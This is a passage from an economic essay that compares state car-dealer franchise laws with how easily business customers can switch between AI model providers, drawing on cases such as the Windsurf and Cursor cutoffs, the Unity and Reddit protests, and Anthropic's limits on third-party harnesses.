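Rogers used the same records, with two more models, and grouped the dealers into as many as 2,100 counties and metropolitan areas. Conditions in the car market may help cause these laws as well as result from them, so he first predicted which states would have one, using facts such as the size of the legislature and the share of workers employed by dealers. He also let the laws' effect vary with population growth. A manufacturer would normally add a dealer in a growing town. If the law prevents this, existing dealers have to handle the extra sales, and their costs and prices rise.

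Rogers estimated that the laws raised prices in the 13 states where they had been in force for at least two years, by 6.1% on average and by 7.6% in areas with growing populations. He found little or no effect where the population was flat or falling. Buyers of the nine models paid about $132 million more in 1978, or roughly $320 a car. Rogers extended the result to every make and all 36 states and estimated a cost of about $3.2 billion a year in 1985 prices, but called this a rough indication.

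Rogers' 6% estimate is probably too high. Rogers put dealers' gross margin at 8% to 20% of the retail price, so a 6% increase would have made up roughly 30% to 70% of that margin. It is also worrying that Eckard estimated 1% from the same sales records, because 1% is outside even Rogers' 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 10%.

In *Do Geographic Entry Restrictions Increase Car Prices?*, Walden (2005) found the opposite. He objected that the earlier studies had not compared identical cars, since a Chevrolet Malibu sold in Georgia was more likely to have air conditioning than one sold in Ohio. This objection is somewhat weaker because Eckard and Rogers both allowed for the wholesale price, which rises with factory options. Walden asked all 1,124 American Honda dealers for a price on the same basic 2003 Accord and received 539 quotes within 36 days. After he allowed for dealers' costs and local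 conditions, quotes in states with entry limits were about $165, or 1%, lower, and lower still where the population had grown.

By then 45 states had entry limits, and only 50 of Walden's 539 dealers were in the other five. Of those 50, 41 were in New York or Maryland, so anything unusual about Honda dealers in those two states could have produced his result. Walden suggested that online shopping had made the laws irrelevant by letting buyers look further away. That is plausible, since dealers who offered a special internet price quoted $429 less than the others. But the laws still kept dealers out. A Florida review that Walden cites found that the state refused 29% of the dealerships proposed there between 1989 and 1995.

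The dealers' national association cites Walden's result in *Dealers' Choice* to answer the older studies. It also argues that a Ford dealer's strongest competitor is the nearest Ford dealer. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, supported this point with data on more than 250,000 sales of ten popular models, finding that competition among local dealers lowered prices by hundreds of dollars a car, according to The Missouri Times' *New study proves the new car dealer network creates price competition*, a press release. Auto Dealer Today's *State Franchise Laws Benefit Consumers, Economic Analysis Concludes* (2016) reported the Center's conclusion that franchise laws therefore lower prices. But this evidence suggests that limits on entry raise prices, because a law that lets one Ford dealer keep out a second denies buyers those savings.

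Entry limits therefore probably raised prices in growing areas, perhaps by a few percent in the 1970s. It is much less certain that they still do.

### Termination laws and the number of outlets

Franchisors say they need to be able to drop a franchisee who cuts corners. A motorway restaurant can save money on cleaning because few of its customers will return anyway, while the damage to the brand falls mostly on the rest of the chain. Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein (2006), in *The Effect of Contract Regulation*, describe the franchisor's choice with three quantities. *W* is what the franchisee expects to earn by keeping the outlet, *F* is what it would gain by cheating, and *X* is what the outlet would earn if the company ran it. The company franchises the outlet when

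*X < W − F*

If *W* is $300,000, *F* is $100,000 and *X* is $150,000 for an outlet, the company franchises it, because *X* is less than *W* − *F*, which is $200,000. A termination law raises *F*, since a cheating franchisee can stay longer or demand a payment to leave. If *F* rises to $170,000, *W* − *F* falls to $130,000 and the company runs the outlet itself. Some outlets would lose money under company management, and if franchising no longer works for them either, they close or never open.

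In 1991 the economists James Brickley, Frederick Dark and Michael Weisbach estimated that termination laws reduced the proportion of franchised outlets by 2% to 5% in industries with many passing customers. They also found that the stock prices of franchise companies operating in California fell by 6.4% on average when that state introduced its law. This fall is weak evidence of harm to the public, because shareholders would also lose if the law merely stopped franchisors from seizing profitable outlets.

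Klick and colleagues avoided this problem by counting outlets. If a law only stops franchisors from taking profitable outlets, those outlets should stay open and the total number should not fall. Using fast-food chains' disclosure documents, they found that the number of franchised outlets fell under Iowa's strict 1992 law. The chains opened more outlets of their own, but not enough to make up the difference.

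They then looked at employment in industries where franchising is common. When states restricted termination, those industries' share of total employment fell, by about 7% according to *Incomplete Contracts and Opportunism in Franchising Arrangements*, another version of the study. The fall was larger in industries with few repeat customers, as the theory predicts. Termination limits had a clear effect only where the state also stopped franchisees from waiving them.

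These results do not measure prices, but they suggest that strong termination laws leave consumers with fewer places to buy from. Iowa's law also restricted new outlets near existing ones, so that restriction, rather than the termination rule, may explain some of the missing restaurants.

A law restricting dealer terminations can push car prices up or down. Lafontaine and Scott Morton (2010), in *State Franchise Laws, Dealer Terminations, and the Auto Crisis*, studied the roughly 2,200 dealerships that General Motors and Chrysler planned to close, and blamed state law for making closures expensive. General Motors alone wanted to go from over 6,200 dealers to 4,100. At its 2007 sales, that would have raised the average from about 620 vehicles per dealer to 930, spreading the cost of each showroom over more sales. But a closure also removes a nearby competitor, and by the Phoenix Center's reasoning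 the remaining dealers can then charge more.

Rogers' results suggest that higher costs mattered more than the extra competition. Laws that required a state authority's permission to cancel a franchise were associated with higher prices for all nine Chevrolet models. The increases were significant for six of them, at roughly 1% to 2%. Laws against forcing cars on dealers were not associated with higher prices, although both Rogers' theory and the pricing model above suggest that they should be.

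### Estimates for direct-sales bans

The most quoted figure on direct sales is a saving of $2,225 on a $26,000 car, or 8.6%. It appears in *Economic Effects of State Bans on Direct Manufacturer Sales to Car Buyers* (Bodisch 2009), which took it from a forecast a Goldman Sachs analyst made in 2000. Opponents of the bans often call the paper a Justice Department study, but Bodisch, an economist there, wrote that the views were his own.

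The forecast concerns a switch to building cars to order, a bigger change than letting manufacturers sell directly. Of the forecast saving, $832 comes from better matching cars to what buyers want and $575 from smaller stocks. Fewer dealerships and lower sales commissions would together save only $768, or about 3% of the price. Buyers also might not receive all of these cost savings. In the pricing model, a manufacturer that sells directly charges halfway between its cost and $100, so it passes on only half of any saving. Strong competition among carmakers would make it pass on more.

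Bodisch's real example was the Chevrolet Celta, which Brazilians could order online from 2000. It cost about 6% less than through ordinary channels, but that was because General Motors passed on some of its tax benefits from the Brazilian government. Buyers still collected the car from a dealer. Fact Checker's *Outdated report on online car sales in Brazil* (2015) noted that campaigners for direct sales were still citing Bodisch's paper.

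ICLE (2026), a law and economics centre that opposes the bans, argues that direct sales would make cars more affordable. It builds on Bodisch's estimate and puts the cost of state franchise laws at $3,934 to $4,992 a car, or roughly 8% to 10% of a $50,000 price. A weakness of both estimates is that neither compares prices before and after a state allowed direct sales.

The theoretical case against the bans is stronger than these estimates. In *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and the Politics of Crony Capitalism*, Crane (2016) writes that the bans were originally meant to protect dealers who could not protect themselves by contract, and that carmakers have since lost much of their power to impose harsh terms. Dealers say that a manufacturer selling directly would have a monopoly over retail. Crane argued in slides for an FTC workshop that a manufacturer with market power can already take its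 profit in the wholesale price and gains nothing from a second markup. In the pricing model, a manufacturer that sells directly charges $60, the same as when retailers compete and $20 less than a protected retailer charges.

The dealers' argument about their investments is stronger, but it applies only to manufacturers that have dealers. The Cato Institute has suggested that any ban on direct sales should cover only those manufacturers, which would let Tesla sell directly to buyers. Such a rule would still deny buyers any savings from direct sales by Ford or General Motors, but it would do much less to keep out new carmakers.

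### Whether protection encourages investment

The best economic defence of these laws is based on the hold-up problem. Suppose a dealer could spend $500,000 on a better service department that would bring in $700,000 of extra profit. If the manufacturer can later take half of that profit by threatening to end the franchise, the dealer expects only $350,000 and does not invest. Customers get worse service, and the manufacturer loses too.

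A contract could prevent this if it listed every unfair demand the manufacturer might make, but nobody can foresee them all. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to franchising in 1990. A law against unfair termination could fill some of the gaps and let dealers invest safely. Mathewson and Winter (1989), in *The Economic Effects of Automobile Dealer Regulation*, asked whether dealer laws do this or just benefit existing dealers at the expense of manufacturers and buyers.

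Rogers tried to test the defence that protection prevents hold-up. He expected more hold-up in places that were not growing, because manufacturers need new dealers in growing areas and have more to lose there from a reputation for mistreating them. Protection should therefore have affected prices most in the places that were not growing, but he found almost no effect there. However, preventing hold-up might improve service without raising prices, and Rogers did not measure service.

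He also argued that dealers had little to lose, because 81% of an average dealer's assets in 1977, such as cash and stock, could easily be put to other uses. This understates the risk to a dealer who has borrowed heavily. If loans had paid for 70% of the assets, the 19% that were harder to put to other uses would equal nearly two-thirds of the owner's equity.

Bodisch thought manufacturers would restrain themselves to protect their reputations, especially since the Big Three's share of sales had fallen from almost 72% in 1997 to about 52% in 2007. Competition for dealers probably helps, but reputation did not stop manufacturers from forcing cars on dealers in the 1930s and 1950s, when dealers had fewer alternatives.

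Klick and colleagues' findings are stronger evidence against the defence. If fear of hold-up had been keeping franchisees from investing, strong termination laws should have produced more franchised outlets, but they produced fewer. Fast food differs from car sales, though, and the owner of a restaurant that depends on passing customers has unusually good reasons to cut corners.

As for service, Dealers' Choice quotes an FTC letter saying that past studies found dealer laws raised prices without notably improving quality. Dealers dispute how well those studies apply today. They can point to the rule requiring fair pay for warranty repairs, which removed a reason to cheat car owners, but that rule does not depend on keeping other dealers out.

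The dealers' association also defends the way dealers obtained these laws, arguing in Dealers' Choice that a legislature serves the public better than a private bargain would because consumer groups and manufacturers can take part. They can, but a buyer who loses $320 on a car every few years has far less reason to attend a hearing than a dealer facing a new competitor. Legislators also have a reason to listen to dealers, who bring in about 20% of state sales taxes, according to Lafontaine and Scott Morton.

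### Which protections look cheap

Entry limits and bans on direct sales seem to cost consumers the most, because both protect dealers from competitors who might charge less. The evidence on entry limits is mixed, and the case against direct-sales bans is mainly theoretical.

Advance notice seems to cost consumers little, since a rule requiring 90 days' notice at worst makes a supplier keep a bad dealer for 90 days. Protection from reprisal should also cost little, because the supplier can still drop a dealer for poor work and appoint another nearby. It could become costly if dealers used their association to fix prices, as many local dealer associations seem to have tried to do before 1939, but competition law already forbids that. Both judgements are inferred from how the rules work, not from measured results.

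Rules about reasons for termination are harder to classify as cheap or costly. If a supplier only has to state its reason, it can still end the contract, and the customer learns what to fix or challenge. A good-cause rule restricts the supplier much more. Rogers, like Klick and colleagues, found signs that strong termination rules are costly, so it would be wrong to count good cause among the cheap protections. Klick and colleagues also found that termination limits had little effect when franchisees could waive them, which suggests that some rules are cheap mainly because suppliers can avoid them.

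## Whether AI customers can switch providers

Car dealers asked legislatures for protection partly because they could not easily leave their manufacturers. AI customers need such protection much less if they can change models quickly and cheaply.

### What a move involves

Suppose a start-up's drafting tool for lawyers runs on an OpenAI model. Switching providers would involve more than the "configuration change" that Silicon Continent describes. The start-up could point its software at another provider's API in minutes, but the rest of the switch would take longer.

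The start-up has spent months adjusting its prompts, the written instructions sent with each request, to suit one model. Another model may follow the same instructions too literally or ignore some of them, so engineers have to rewrite them. They then need test cases with known good answers to check whether the new model does the job as well. If the start-up has paid to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the start-up's own examples, it usually has to leave the fine-tuned model on the provider's servers, but it keeps the examples and can train again elsewhere.

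Connections to other software also cause trouble, especially in long tasks. A model may have to search a firm's files, open a contract and fill in a form, choosing the right tool each time. A model that chooses wrongly in one step out of 50 will finish a 20-step task without such an error only 67% of the time (0.98^20). One that chooses wrongly in one step out of 200 will do so 90% of the time. Two models that seem equally good in a short trial can therefore perform very differently in a finished product.

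Enterprise customers face other obstacles to switching. A bank's security staff and lawyers review where a new provider stores data and who can read it, which can take longer than the engineering. Many companies have also committed to spend a certain amount with one cloud company. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan reported that Amazon's and Google's clouds offered Claude natively, while only Microsoft's offered GPT-5 natively. A firm with an unspent commitment to Amazon therefore had a reason other than quality to stay with Claude. Such commitments matter a lot to Anthropic, which gets 48% of its revenue through cloud partners, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*. But a cloud company that sells several models makes it easier for customers to try another one without a new contract.

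Finally, users have preferences. Some programmers choose a coding tool because it offers Claude, and its maker cannot change their minds by rewriting prompts.

Customers have to do some of this work even if they stay, because providers retire old models and the replacements also need new prompts and tests. In the earlier hypothetical example, switching providers would cost the app $600,000, so its provider could raise the $2 million annual bill by up to 10% without losing the app as a customer. If the app has to spend $250,000 of that anyway when the provider retires its current model, switching then costs only $350,000 extra, and the largest increase the provider could impose without losing the app falls to just under 6%.

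### How much customers switch

Much of the data comes from investors. Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, found in a mid-2025 survey that only 11% of companies building on AI models had changed provider in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Yet a later Menlo survey of 495 American business decision-makers, cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023.

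Both findings can be true in a market that doubles in a year. Most of the spending is new, so a provider can take the lead by winning it while its rivals keep their existing customers. The change of leader since 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of easy switching than it looks.

Customers can prepare to switch by multi-homing, which means building a product that can run on models from several providers. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and Cursor, 37% said their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. The share that could switch is probably smaller, because some companies use different models for different jobs. A company that writes code with Claude and summarises meetings with Gemini may have no substitute ready for either.

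Rippling, a company that makes personnel software, is a clearer example of switching. In May 2026, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work of its hundreds of engineers and OpenAI's handled 16%. By October the positions had reversed, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, which attributes the change to OpenAI's lower prices. This is probably the easiest kind of switch, because the engineers were using the models as tools in their own work. A firm that has sold hospitals a product tested on one model cannot switch as easily.

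A customer can also stay with a provider and buy less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that American companies were openly worrying about the cost of AI by June 2026. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduced figures from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks the bills of 70,000 businesses. In July, those businesses put only 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models toward Fable 5, the company's best public model, and 28% toward the older Opus 4.8.

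Anthropic seems to take these alternatives seriously when it sets prices. It had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, by 50% on 1 September 2026, but cancelled the increase. List prices can still mislead, because providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. AllMind also notes that Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a customer that upgrades from an older model at the same list price can pay about 30% more for the same text.

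Analysts disagree about how easily AI customers can switch providers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* argued in 2025 that Anthropic's two largest customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, could switch with "relatively little friction". PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that large companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software and compliance procedures that they will not switch even to a better model. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to fade within a year or so, but the difficulty of switching to last. Both may be right about different customers, because Cursor built its product to let users choose a model, while a large bank builds its procedures around whichever model its reviewers approved.

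### The Windsurf and Cursor terminations

A customer that chooses to leave a provider can decide when to move, but if the provider ends the relationship, the customer has only the notice period to find a replacement. This happened to two coding companies, and preparation made a large difference.

In early June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf was badly exposed because its default model was a version of Claude that, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, it had fine-tuned. Its chief executive said it had wanted to pay Anthropic for full capacity. Windsurf bought some access to Claude from other companies that host it, stopped offering Claude to free users and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief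 executive and some of its staff, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest. Under its new owner, Windsurf regained full access to Claude.

Cursor had begun preparing well before OpenAI's notice. On 5 January 2026, its chief executive, Michael Truell, called what employees later described as an emergency meeting. According to Sina's *4个MIT的00后，两年干出全球最火AI编程工具，600亿美元卖给了SpaceX* (2026), Truell told them that the company must start training its own models at once and stop relying entirely on Claude. In July, Cursor gave users on every plan access to Grok 4.5, a model it had developed with SpaceX's AI division. When OpenAI gave notice in August, Cursor said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its traffic.

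| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What prompted the decision | Reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf | SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days, later extended |
| Provider's reasons | Scarce capacity, and reluctance to supply OpenAI | Earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies |
| Importance of that provider | Its model was the default | About 5% of traffic, by Cursor's count |
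| Alternatives | Claude through other hosts, Gemini | Claude, Grok 4.5, users' own OpenAI accounts |
| Outcome | Claude returned under a different buyer | New agreement before any cut-off |

OpenAI never carried out its threat. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reported that the deal also covers Astra, the model OpenAI had said it would withhold. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs.

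These terms are fairly consistent with OpenAI's stated reason for leaving, which was its distrust of SpaceX. A company that only wanted to weaken a rival's coding tool probably would not have supplied its best public model. But neither company has disclosed what else it gave or received, so commercial motives may also have mattered.

Even if OpenAI had cut Cursor off completely, Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models by opening their own OpenAI accounts, paying standard prices and connecting those accounts to the editor. Cursor would have lost some control over prices and features.

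Cursor also had help that few start-ups could expect. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, an Anthropic co-founder said the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). That January, Anthropic had stopped staff at Musk's xAI from using Claude through Cursor, but SpaceX had since absorbed xAI, and Anthropic had agreed to buy large amounts of computing power from SpaceX. A provider is much less likely to cut off a customer whose owner runs data centres the provider needs.

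European law would do little for a start-up in Windsurf's position either. Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on cloud switching protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

### When the provider loses control

On about 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity model that Fable 5 is based on. Anthropic had to shut both down almost overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that about two and a half weeks later the department dropped the licence requirement. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for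 future models. Access began to return on 1 July.

A good-cause rule would not have helped customers here, because Anthropic did not want to cut them off. Customers needed a working substitute, and those using Anthropic's older models already had one. The Ramp figures suggest that most spending was on models other than Fable 5. However, they cover the month after the shutdown, and the shutdown may have put some buyers off.

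A second American provider only partly protects against this risk, because the same government can restrict both. By August the government had pressed both OpenAI and Anthropic to release some new models in stages, at first only to individually approved customers. A business can guard against such an order by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, which no provider can switch off.

### Open-weight models and customers' own models

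The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American models by some months. How much the lag matters depends on the job. A model six months behind is adequate for sorting invoices if the best models could already do that a year ago, but it may be useless to a coding tool whose competitors offer the newest model.

An open-weight model is free to download, but running it costs money. Suppose the servers and an engineer to maintain them cost $60,000 a month, while a provider charges 3 cents per request. Running its own model saves a business money only if it makes more than 2 million requests a month. A business that makes fewer can usually rent the same model from a hosting company and pay by use. It then has some of the protection that Bertrand's model of price competition predicts, because several hosts can offer an identical product and no single host can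 cut it off from the model.

American alternatives improved in October 2026, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. The model runs on two powerful desktop computers, though serving thousands of users would take far more. Like Silicon Continent, *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models limit what other providers can charge, and adds that they can do so without winning much of the market. A customer that never installs an open-weight model can still mention one when negotiating. PitchBook doubts that open-weight models are full substitutes for companies spending over $1 million a year, because these customers also pay for support and for integration with their own systems.

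In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees said American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models was a security risk. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as adopters, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and strengthening American open-weight models. If the ban were adopted, a start-up with government customers would have to keep a second model for them or give up the Chinese one.

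The chairs also warned that removing Chinese models later would take years. If so, moving off any company's model is much harder than changing a configuration setting. Start-ups campaigned to keep access to Chinese models, which suggests they value the alternative even if they mostly buy from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Restrictions would also affect customers that train their own models. Few application developers can afford to train a model from scratch, so they generally train an open-weight model further on data from their own product. Harvey, the legal AI company, and Cursor have both begun training models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, which relays reporting by The Information. The providers limit this option by banning customers from developing competing models.

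A model trained this way can do well on a narrow job for which the customer has unusually good data, such as predicting a programmer's next edit. Competing across many kinds of work takes far more computing power. Cursor got that power, and became less dependent on other model providers, by selling itself for $60 billion to SpaceX, which is itself a provider. Most other start-ups that rely on Claude cannot expect a similar offer.

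### Models that are not for sale

Customers can switch only among the models that providers are willing to sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI each kept their best model for their own products, switching from one to the other would not help an app that competes with both.

The article by 龙 describes three reasons AI companies might withhold their best models from customers. The first is safety, since future models may be dangerous in the hands of hackers or people developing biological weapons. The second is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a better model's answers. A former Anthropic researcher said it was basically impossible to prevent this entirely while selling access. The third is profit, and some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its most advanced technology for its own applications. Canva, a design company that buys Anthropic's models, already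 competes with an Anthropic design product.

Providers can also sell a weaker version of a model. Anthropic deliberately reduced Fable's cybersecurity abilities, and a provider does not have to make the same reduction in the model behind its own product. A security start-up could therefore be buying a worse model than the one its supplier uses to compete with it. The reduction may well be right on safety grounds, but it would still put the start-up at a disadvantage.

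Withholding all its models from outside customers would be extremely expensive for a provider. In the first half of 2026, enterprise customers who pay by use accounted for about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Refusing outright to supply competitors could also prompt an antitrust investigation. Delaying outsiders' access to a new model by a few months costs much less and is easier to explain. If most customers buy cheaper models anyway, few would notice the delay immediately, but those that compete directly with the provider would.

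AI companies may never sell some of their models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If both companies did so, customers could not get access to those models by switching from one company to the other.

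### What a threat to leave is worth

Anthropic's customers have an unusually clear right to leave. Kahn reported that Anthropic warned investors, in its filing for a stock market listing, that many contracts let customers reduce their use or terminate with little or no notice. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A customer can therefore credibly threaten to leave without legal help, but the threat may be too small to influence Anthropic.

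Suppose 200 start-ups, each spending $1 million a quarter, threaten to leave together. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the group's share is

*200 × $1 million ÷ $17 billion = 1.2%*

Anthropic's revenue had been about $11.5 billion in the previous quarter. At that rate of growth, the company would replace the lost $200 million in roughly three days.

The assumption of $1 million a quarter is also generous. Using figures from the filing, Sacra, an investment research company, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. They accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $550,000 a quarter each. The 200 start-ups would each be spending nearly twice that.

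In 2025, two customers could have hurt Anthropic. Cursor and GitHub Copilot brought in about $1.2 billion of its $4 billion in annual revenue at the time, according to VentureBeat's sources. That is 30%, although the same article puts their share at nearly a quarter. Threatening 30% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would take 5,100 start-ups spending $1 million each. Anthropic's growth has made it much less dependent on any one coding tool and harder for small customers to threaten, even as a group.

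As in Galbraith's point about shortages, how much Anthropic loses when customers leave also depends on whether it has spare computing power. In the third quarter it spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term computing to meet demand. If 200 start-ups had left then, it could have used that capacity to serve other customers or rented less, and might have lost very little.

Losing customers would cost Anthropic more if demand fell. It has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and it owes much of that no matter how little its customers use. With idle capacity, it would lose nearly all of the $200 million each quarter, or $600 million over nine months. That would matter to shareholders, because Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion. Customers will have the most leverage when growth slows, which Anthropic told investors to expect.

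Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering enterprise customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending that they cannot cancel. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or roughly four months of revenue at its first-half rate. Until the contract ends, a customer that signs gives up much of its power to threaten to leave. Large customers are the most likely to get such an offer, and without them the start-ups would have even less bargaining power.

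## What protests by software and AI customers have changed

If 200 start-ups left Anthropic, it could probably replace their business within days. Yet large software companies have sometimes backed down after customers protested, even when no law or contract required them to. Two disputes in 2023 had very different results.

### Unity and Reddit in 2023

Unity sells a game engine, which developers use to build games and which runs inside every copy. On 12 September 2023, it announced a "runtime fee" of up to 20 cents per install, starting in January 2024, for games that had passed certain levels of revenue and installs. The fee would also cover new installs of games already on sale. If a free mobile game on one of Unity's cheaper plans had already passed those levels and then earned $300,000 from a million new installs, its developer would have owed Unity $200,000. Moving a finished game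 to another engine can take a year or more, so the fee was close to a textbook case of hold-up.

Many developers said they would build their next game with Epic's Unreal engine or Godot, which is free and open-source. A group of mobile studios switched off Unity's advertising service in their games. This hurt Unity immediately because it earned more from advertising than from the engine. Ten days after the announcement, Unity exempted games built with existing versions of the engine and any game earning under $1 million a year, and capped the fee at 2.5% of revenue for the rest. The game in the example would have owed nothing. Unity's chief executive left in October. In September 2024 his successor cancelled the fee but raised subscription prices by 8% for the professional plan and 25% for the enterprise plan.

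Reddit hosts discussion forums run by volunteer moderators. Independent developers had built apps for reading it, using an API that cost them nothing. On 31 May 2023, Reddit told them it would charge $12,000 for every 50 million requests from 1 July. Christian Selig, who made the popular app Apollo, said it had made about 7 billion requests in the previous month. His bill would have been

*7 billion ÷ 50 million × $12,000 = $1.68 million a month*

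or about $20 million a year. In protest, the moderators of more than 8,000 forums closed them to the public, most for two days in mid-June. Reddit kept its prices and warned moderators who stayed closed that it could replace them. It exempted moderators' tools and some non-commercial apps for disabled people. Apollo and several other apps shut down on 30 June, while a few survived by charging their users.

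The protests probably had different results because the protesters could withhold different things. Unity's income came from game developers, who could stop some of it the same day. They also had to decide whether to trust Unity with games that would take years to make. Reddit earned its money from advertisements, which the independent apps generally did not show. It therefore lost little when an app closed, and it gained if the app's users moved to Reddit's own app. The moderators had more leverage than the app makers, but most had said in advance when they would reopen their forums. Reddit also wanted AI companies to pay for its data, which was harder to achieve while the API was free.

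Two cases can't prove this explanation, and Unity's fee was also unusually easy to attack because nobody could say exactly how the company would count installs. If the explanation is right, protests by AI customers are more likely to work against a model provider that needs their money, as Unity did, than against one that, like Reddit, would rather serve their users itself.

### Claude subscriptions in outside tools

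Anthropic sells Claude to programmers in two ways. The API charges for each token, while a subscription costs $20 to $200 a month and includes a limited amount of use. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, which is software that runs a model through the many steps of a task. Subscribers discovered that they could also use third-party harnesses on their plans. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that heavy users got 15 to 30 times as much use from a subscription as the same money would have bought through the API.

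In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside tools that presented themselves to its servers as Claude Code. The best known was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, justified the block by saying that outside tools caused faults that Anthropic could not diagnose and that users blamed on Claude. VentureBeat reported that he also admitted the new safeguards had banned some accounts by mistake. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Anthropic kept the block, and OpenCode's team began selling its own $200 plan and arranged with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode.

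The next dispute was over OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and can work unattended all day. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025. Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep supporting the project.

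On Friday 3 April, Anthropic told subscribers that from the next day their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw or other outside harnesses. Subscribers could still use Claude with these tools if they paid API prices or bought "extra usage". Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change, but they said they only delayed it by a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

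Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, which they had to claim by 17 April. It told customers in an email, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), that the credit was "to make the transition easier". Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) describes the same credit as a celebration of its new prepaid bundles.

#### Was Anthropic short of capacity?

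Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API. Anthropic had already tightened limits at busy times, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*.

The costs were certainly large. The Next Web reported that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices, and that more than 135,000 copies were running. API prices include a profit, so Anthropic's own cost would have been lower. If computing cost it 40% of the API price, a $200 subscription would lose money once the subscriber had used

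*$200 ÷ 0.40 = $500*

worth of Claude in a month. At the lower estimate, an agent would reach that in half a day. Even if computing cost only a tenth of the API price, the agent would need just two days. Most subscribers presumably used far less than this, but the heaviest ones were plainly costing Anthropic money.

This explains why Anthropic would limit heavy use, but only partly why it exempted Claude Code. A user of the discussion site Hacker News, quoted by VentureBeat, said that a month of Claude Code could easily use over $1,000 worth of tokens too. Anthropic's best answer is that Claude Code is designed to save computing by reusing text that the servers have already processed, which Cherny said outside tools often failed to do. Still, Anthropic could have set one limit on computing for every subscriber and let wasteful tools exhaust it sooner. A programmer suggested something similar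 in a Hacker News thread where Peter Steinberger was defending OpenClaw.

The rule also clearly benefited Anthropic commercially. Outside harnesses had to compete with Claude Code even though their users paid perhaps 15 times as much for the same model. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open-source tools. He worked for OpenAI by then, so he had an interest too, but a neutrality rule would target exactly this kind of price difference.

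#### OpenAI's offers and Anthropic's retreat

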